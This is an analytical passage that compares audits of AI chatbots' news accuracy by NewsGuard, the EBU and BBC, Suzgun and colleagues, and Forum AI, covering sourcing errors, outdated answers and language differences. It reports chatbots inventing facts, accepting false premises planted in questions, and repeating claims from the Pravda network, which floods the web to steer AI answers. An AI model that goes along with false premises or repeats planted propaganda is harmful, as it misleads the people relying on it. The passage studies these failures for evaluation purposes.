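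NewsGuard blames live search, because chatbots that used to cite a training cutoff now take text from unreliable websites. But according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), AI companies also changed their chatbots that year to answer more prompts. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes.

Suzgun and colleagues ran a cleaner test by switching search off. Chatbots correctly answered 51% to 61% of multiple-choice questions about US and Canadian news without search, and 89% to 97% with it. Search therefore helps a lot with ordinary news questions, even if it makes answers worse on questions that NewsGuard chose because a false story was circulating.

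The rates also vary a lot between rounds. NewsGuard (2025) counted 94 false answers out of 330 in June 2025, or 28%. The rate fell to 20% in July (NewsGuard, *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025), so the rise from July to August was almost as large as the rise over the whole year.

Each round has about 300 answers but covers only ten claims, and answers about the same claim probably tend to be right or wrong together. If the false-answer rate varied between claims with a standard deviation of 25 points (a figure assumed for illustration), the difference between two rounds would have a standard error of about 11 points, so a 17-point rise could be partly chance. The fall in refusals is more convincing because it continued through the summer, from about 12% in June to 5% in July and none in August.

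NewsGuard's audits became quarterly in 2026. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a false-answer rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots in January. NewsGuard tested the same chatbots again in May but left the rate out of its public summary.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) described an experiment NPR ran with NewsGuard. Chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories spread by foreign states. The AI summaries above search results did worse, though they also pushed back most of the time. The chatbots also did better than ordinary search engines. Most audits lack this comparison, although many people who don't ask a chatbot will use a search engine instead.

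### The public broadcasters' study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). It covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of four assistants 30 real audience questions.

Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. A "significant" issue was one that could materially mislead the user.

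| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Only 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy, so the 45% is not an error rate. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

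Gemini did badly mainly because 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page, and 54% named a source incorrectly or in a way that nobody could check. The test may have contributed, because every question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The EBU suspects that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. Someone who asks the same question without that instruction might see fewer of these errors.

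The raters also had a stake in the result, because they worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's data with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. Refusals also fell, from 13 to one, although the EBU cites NewsGuard's figures to argue that assistants make more errors when they try to answer everything. The first round had only 362 answers and the second 237, so the improvement in accuracy could be due to chance. The BBC also tested some paid versions in the first round but only free ones in the second.

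The EBU (2025) said it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. No follow-up study seems to have appeared, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still using the 2025 figures in July 2026. The study tested ChatGPT running on GPT-4o and Gemini running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models are now old, so the study's examples of how answers go wrong are probably more useful today than its percentages.

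### Outdated, invented and misread

The EBU calls outdated information one of the most common accuracy problems, but it doesn't give a separate rate for it. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) does sort the examples by type, which makes it possible to ask whether fresher text would have prevented each error:

| Fault | Example | Would fresher text have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful use of an old source | Copilot said that Sweden hadn't joined NATO, citing a 2023 news story | Yes |
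| Invented facts | ChatGPT named English counties with special bird flu rules that didn't exist | No |
| Misread source | Gemini said that US tariffs applied to "fentanyl-related items", which the cited page contradicted | No |
| Missing coverage taken as a denial | Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian site about Elon Musk giving a Nazi salute, and concluded that according to the site he hadn't | Only if the site had covered it |

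Even in the NATO example, a rule about page revisions would have made no difference. The 2023 story was correct when the broadcaster published it, and news sites usually report later events in new articles, so Copilot needed to choose a different page.

Like Perplexity in the last example, Gemini denied a real event. It told Finnish and Portuguese testers that NASA astronauts had not been stuck in space, and suggested that the user might be thinking of a film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

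Suzgun and colleagues attributed 1.8% of errors to old information or confused dates, which is still the most precise figure for outdated answers. They consider it too low because many of the errors they classified as "source divergence" (32.7% of the total) also involved mixed-up dates.

### Three days of answers about the pope

Nobody seems to have published a record of what assistants said hour by hour as a story broke. The closest case in the EBU study is the question "Who is the Pope?" Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV had succeeded him by the time the broadcasters asked. The report dates three wrong answers:

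| Date | Assistant and language | Answer | Sources given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | ChatGPT, Swedish | Francis is the current leader of the Church | A page from the Finnish broadcaster Yle, and Wikipedia's article about Yle |
| 29 May | Gemini, Dutch | Francis | None |
| 30 May | Copilot, Dutch | Francis, who "died on April 21, 2025" | Dutch Wikipedia's article on Francis |

Review delay is an unlikely explanation for any of these. The answers came more than five weeks after the death, and even the high estimate for German Wikipedia puts the mean wait at about six days. Copilot gave the date of death and linked to Wikipedia for it, so the text it used was apparently recent enough. According to the toolkit, the correct answer was also available in ChatGPT's cited source. The old fact probably came from the models' training, and serving the latest revision wouldn't have removed it. (The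 report prints these answers as examples of errors, so they don't show how often the assistants named the right pope.)

Death tolls cause a different problem because several figures are correct at different times. When asked how many people had died in that spring's earthquake in Myanmar, the assistants gave answers with significant issues 47% of the time, not counting sourcing problems. By then the story was no longer developing quickly. Yle's journalists noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one account. A hybrid policy that supplies two revisions of a page could cause the same confusion.

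NewsGuard's June 2025 round covered events that were still unfolding, including the war between Israel and Iran and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers. NewsGuard attributes the false answers partly to false claims spreading widely before accurate reports were available. In that situation, using the newest text can be worse than using none, and waiting helps if accurate reporting arrives before the wait ends. NewsGuard would have had to repeat each question through the day and save the sources to find out how long a wait would have been enough.

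### The Pravda network

Some publishers flood the web with text to influence AI systems. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the Moscow-based Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, aiming to influence chatbots' answers more than human readers. The tactic should work best on topics with little reliable coverage, where search engines have few better pages to return. Lawfare also argues that propaganda fills such gaps and that chatbots repeat it.

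In early 2025, NewsGuard found that ten chatbots repeated a Russian propaganda network's false claims 33% of the time and that seven of them cited its articles, according to Daily Declaration's *Sobering Study Uncovers Russian Propaganda in AI Chatbots* (2025). How often this happens in normal use is disputed. The 33% figure doesn't measure this, because NewsGuard asked only about claims it had already found on the network. As a hypothetical example, if one news question in 200 touched on such a claim, a 33% rate would affect about one news answer in 600.

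A chatbot can also pick up the same claim from another site. A link to the network is better evidence of its influence, but a count of seven chatbots out of ten doesn't distinguish a chatbot that linked once from one that linked constantly. NPR found in 2026 that chatbots mostly pushed back against state falsehoods, which suggests that they don't usually repeat such claims, even on this kind of question.

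Individual cases at least establish that assistants do use such sources:

- In the August 2025 audit, chatbots repeated a false claim about Moldova and linked to Pravda sites, Euronews reports.
- Czech Radio found that ChatGPT and Copilot, asked why Volodymyr Zelensky doesn't wear suits, both used a site that the Czech army's secret service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation.
- NewsGuard asked in Mandarin how many people had signed a petition to impeach Taiwan's president. DeepSeek cited a May 2026 article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, which put the number at over a third of the population. Copilot cited a December 2025 article from a fake news site that the Chinese government reportedly controls.
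- In September 2026, Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported a similar finding by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders.

Copilot's source in the Taiwan case was at least four months old, so neither a 24-hour nor a 90-day wait would have excluded it. None of these sites is a wiki, where volunteers might have removed the claim during the wait.

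### How the choice of questions changes the result

Suzgun and colleagues measured the effect of a question's wording by changing one detail in questions about real news, for example by crediting a statistic to the Heritage Foundation when it came from another group. Four chatbots that had answered 88% to 96% of the normal questions correctly scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. NewsGuard's leading prompts also contain a false premise.

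Accuracy also depends on the subject. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error.

| Audit | What the testers asked about | Faulty answers |
|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, normal questions | Details in same-day BBC reports | 12% wrong |
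| EBU | Questions from broadcasters' audiences | 20% with a significant accuracy issue |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in circulation | 35% repeated the claim |
| Forum AI | Elections | Nearly 36% with a factual error |
| Suzgun and colleagues, altered questions | Real news with one false detail | 30% to 81% wrong |

These figures can't be used to rank the assistants or tell whether they are improving, because the products, dates and definitions all differ. Forum AI's result rises from 36% to 90% if bias and poor choice of sources are also counted. In the EBU study, which used the same assistants and raters for both questions, significant issues other than sourcing affected 9% of answers about the number of World Cup host countries and 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

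Results also vary by language. For NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages. In Russian and Chinese, more than half of the responses were false or refusals. In the BBC-based test, accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other five languages. For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

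### Which revision did the assistant read?

For questions about breaking news, the version of Wikipedia that an assistant reads could matter a good deal. English Wikipedia was the most cited source across the BBC-based test. In the EBU study, Radio-Canada found that 58% of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers were Wikipedia pages. The EBU suggests this may be because Canadian media companies are suing OpenAI over copyright. If publishers' restrictions lead assistants to use Wikipedia more, its review delays will affect more answers.

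A citation gives only a page's address. The assistant may have read the latest revision, an older stored copy or just a search snippet, and the audits did not record which. Their results therefore can't show whether a reviewed-only rule would have prevented a false answer or caused an outdated one.

Auditors could narrow this down with little extra work by saving the exact time of each answer. They could then compare the reviewed and latest revisions as of that time, as in the replay test described earlier, and count the errors that appear in only one of them. This would give an upper limit on how many errors in answers citing Wikipedia a different revision policy could have prevented, though it wouldn't prove what the assistant read.

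Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models judged claims poorly even with web search, but did better when researchers gave them curated evidence. The fact-checking task doesn't measure how much recent news a curated collection would miss.

The European media project ChatEurope runs a chatbot that answers only from checked news articles, which could help measure the freshness cost. Testers could ask it and an assistant with open web search the same questions every hour during an event, then count the false claims ChatEurope's chatbot avoids and the updates it lacks. The two products may use different models, so running one model with each set of sources would be a better test.
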